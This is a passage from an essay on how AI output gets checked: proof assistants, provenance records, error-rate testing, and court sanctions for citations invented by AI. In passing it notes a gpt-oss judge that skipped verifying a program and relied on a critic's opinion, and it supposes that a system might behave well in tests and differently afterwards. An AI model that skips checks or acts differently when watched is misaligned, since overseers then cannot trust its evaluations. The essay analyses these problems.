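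An easy test only helps if someone runs it. Unsupported citations remain common in medical papers, and most of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues traced from preprints survived into the published versions. Many people could easily have caught these errors, but few looked. Some models also skipped checks, as when the gpt-oss judge relied on a critic's opinion of a program instead of checking the program itself. A proof assistant avoids this problem because it checks every step whenever someone runs it.

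A check needs a testable objection and a checker who is able and willing to test it. Outside evidence can make an objection testable, and so can running a program. Outside evidence also reduces correlated errors, because a document is less likely than a second model to repeat the first model's mistake.

How long a correction lasts affects whether the check is worth the effort. If someone spends ten minutes correcting an encyclopedia article that 1,000 people then read, the effort works out to 0.6 seconds per reader. Ten minutes spent correcting a chatbot usually helps one person, because the conversation doesn't change the model's parameters and the next user may get the same wrong answer.

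### Someone still has to know

One objection is that these conditions make social verification depend on the individual ability it was supposed to replace. A search works only if someone can recognise a good source, and a discussion needs a member who can find the answer or part of it.

The objection is correct, but checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can be very hard, while multiplying them to confirm the result is easy. Many people in Trouche's online experiment couldn't solve a puzzle alone but recognised the solution when they read a good argument for it, so one capable person can lead many others to the right answer.

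Checking helps much less when recognising a right answer takes almost as much skill as producing it. That is probably why Recchia's freelancers couldn't improve on GPT-4's answers about law and surgery, even with a search engine.

A practice can also rely on skilled work that people did long before the check. Anyone who runs Lean benefits from the work of the experts who designed and examined its kernel, without needing much of their expertise.

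### Nothing to lose

A competent checker may still be unwilling to do the work. An author who invents a source may lose a job or a reputation, and a lawyer who does so may lose a licence. AI systems seem to lack these reasons to be careful. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can properly trust an AI system, because it can't be held to account.

*Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops a version of this argument as a hypothesis. It proposes that because people can't see one another's intentions, trust rests on groups that notice and push back when members break norms. Its main evidence is a 2002 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which participants paid to punish people who didn't cooperate, even though they gained nothing material by it. Cooperation held while punishment was available and collapsed without it.

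The essay attributes this behaviour to feelings such as guilt, anger and fear of exclusion, which evolved because people needed one another to survive. An AI system has no comparable stake. Training can take away reward, but the designers chose that reward, and it doesn't make the system depend on anyone. According to the essay, they also couldn't train the missing disposition into it, because most of what restrains people was never written down.

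This argument is stronger for honesty than for accuracy. The essay acknowledges that people trust bridges and calculators, which have nothing to lose either. It also cites research showing that one betrayal can outweigh a long record of honesty, while one failure rarely ruins a reputation for competence. If an AI system's errors are failures of ability, its past accuracy is a reasonable guide to its future accuracy. That record is much less useful if the system behaves well during tests and differently afterwards. The essay is right that searching inside a model might reveal a hidden aim but can't easily prove there is none.

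### Measurement and records as substitutes

Marchal and colleagues at Google answer that a system can be reliable without understanding truth or caring about it. They want developers to show that a system meets an agreed standard in each field before people depend on it there. Experts would supervise the tests, some of which would try to make the system fail, while others would check whether its answers stay accurate as the facts change.

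Measurement works well for a narrow tool with a fixed task, but it takes many tests to establish a low error rate. Suppose a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system answers 300 test questions correctly, a tester can be fairly confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. Even this assumes that real use resembles the tests and that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

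Marchal and colleagues also propose that AI systems keep records that make their claims easier to challenge. A signed provenance record would identify the system that produced a document, the model it ran on and the person who authorised the work. An audit trail would list the evidence behind a conclusion, the weight given to each piece and what would overturn the conclusion. For example, it might show that a system judged a drug safe on the basis of three trials, and that this judgment would not hold if the largest trial proved unsound. A doctor would then know which trial to examine first. If two systems disagreed, a third could compare their records.

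These records would give checkers small objections to test, but Marchal and colleagues acknowledge several problems. A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Users may ignore a long explanation, or trust an answer more just because it comes with one. Identity records could also help governments or companies monitor people.

Better provenance records would make checking easier and help establish who was responsible, but the history of citation suggests that people would still need a reason to use them. A reference list is already a simple provenance record, and most readers never use it.

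### Making the user pay

The person using an AI system can have that reason even if the system can't. Courts are a natural test, because a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, whatever tool produced them. Opposing lawyers also have a strong motive to find mistakes, and anyone can check whether a cited case exists.

The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, they submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

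*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database counts court decisions rather than penalties, and it can't include invented cases that nobody noticed.

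The number of cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, but new cases take time to reach the database. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the current total leaves 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin seems to have added about 230 of those since then. Similar additions could remove much of the apparent decline.

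Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, not to fear of punishment. Lawyers are probably using AI more, which makes a falling count more encouraging. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. No court has compared similar groups of lawyers with and without the threat of sanctions, so the effect of that threat is unknown.

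Most penalties have been modest. Charlotin lists 50 decisions for 4–17 November 2025, and only four record a monetary penalty. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026. It found professional sanctions in 116 and a sum of more than $1 in 158, with a median of $3,000.

A simple calculation shows how weak a deterrent this is. Suppose it takes $900 worth of a lawyer's time to check every citation in a brief. An unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented case, and the court notices half of these. With a fine of $3,000, skipping the check costs the lawyer an average of

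0.1 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $150.

Checking would pay for itself only if the total loss from getting caught exceeded $18,000. Damage to a lawyer's reputation may well cost that much. If software can look up every case for $5, the $3,000 fine alone would justify using it. Free Law Project, the non-profit organisation that published Hicks's article, already provides such a service to developers.

### Who gets punished, and for what

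Many of the people who submit invented cases have no professional reputation to lose. About 60% of the American entries in Vaquill's count involve people who represented themselves. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges have not imposed large fines on these litigants. A large fine would punish someone who may have used a chatbot because they couldn't afford a lawyer.

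Even lawyers differ in how much support they have. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices. Small firms are common in American law, so this doesn't prove that they make more mistakes, but a solo lawyer has no colleague to read a draft. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts criticised four times in 30 days, so the threat of punishment evidently didn't make them careful enough.

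Fear of punishment can also lead people to hide their mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals court listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in one brief. The lawyer first blamed publicly available versions of the cases and admitted using AI only after the court asked directly. The judges found none of the quotations in those sources and fined the lawyer $2,500. According to Vaquill, they wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge in a Delaware case fined two lawyers $3,000 but not a third, who took responsibility for the filing despite having received it at the last minute. Such leniency gives lawyers a reason to admit errors early.

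Errors also harm people other than the user. Pfefferkorn points out that clients can lose out through their lawyers' mistakes, while opponents and judges spend time looking for cases that don't exist. Some courts now order compensation for part of this harm. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes an order to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered false citations. Such orders also reward checking, which few of the other practices do.

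Sanctions work best against errors that are easy to prove. As with scholarly references, a database lookup can expose an invented case but can't show whether a real case supports the claim it is cited for. Hicks adds that another kind of database can show whether a later court overturned a case, but only a lawyer who knows the client's situation is likely to notice that a brief has given up a strong argument. *Fletcher* notes that AI errors are now often false quotations from real cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17–33% even in specialised legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering.

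### Losing the skill to check

Putting the burden on users assumes that they can check an AI system's output. Hila worries that dependable systems will erode this ability. Hila distinguishes knowing that a source is reliable from understanding why a claim is true. Someone who can get the right answer from AI has less reason to understand why it is right, and people who stop trying to understand become worse at judging claims in their work and as citizens. If many people stop trying, fewer will be able to tell when the system is wrong.

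The problem could get worse as AI improves. Suppose a lawyer checks 20 citations in each brief. If 10% of the citations are wrong, the lawyer finds about two errors per brief and has good reason to keep checking. If only 0.1% are wrong, an error appears about once in 50 briefs. Checking will then seem pointless most of the time, and the lawyer will get little practice at recognising a bad citation.

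Hila's argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how much skill people lose. Marchal and colleagues share the concern but note that the effects may take years to appear. People also don't need to keep every skill. A mathematician can let Lean check millions of proof steps and still examine the theorem's statement, which requires understanding but far less time. The danger is greater in fields such as law and medicine, where no program can do the rest of the checking.

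Hila recommends norms for individual users and institutions, along with legal limits on how AI systems communicate. Marchal and colleagues suggest designing systems to support a person's reasoning instead of replacing it, for example by asking what the user thinks of an essay's structure before offering to write it. Employers could also occasionally plant known errors in drafts, which would give checkers practice and show whether their detection rate was falling.
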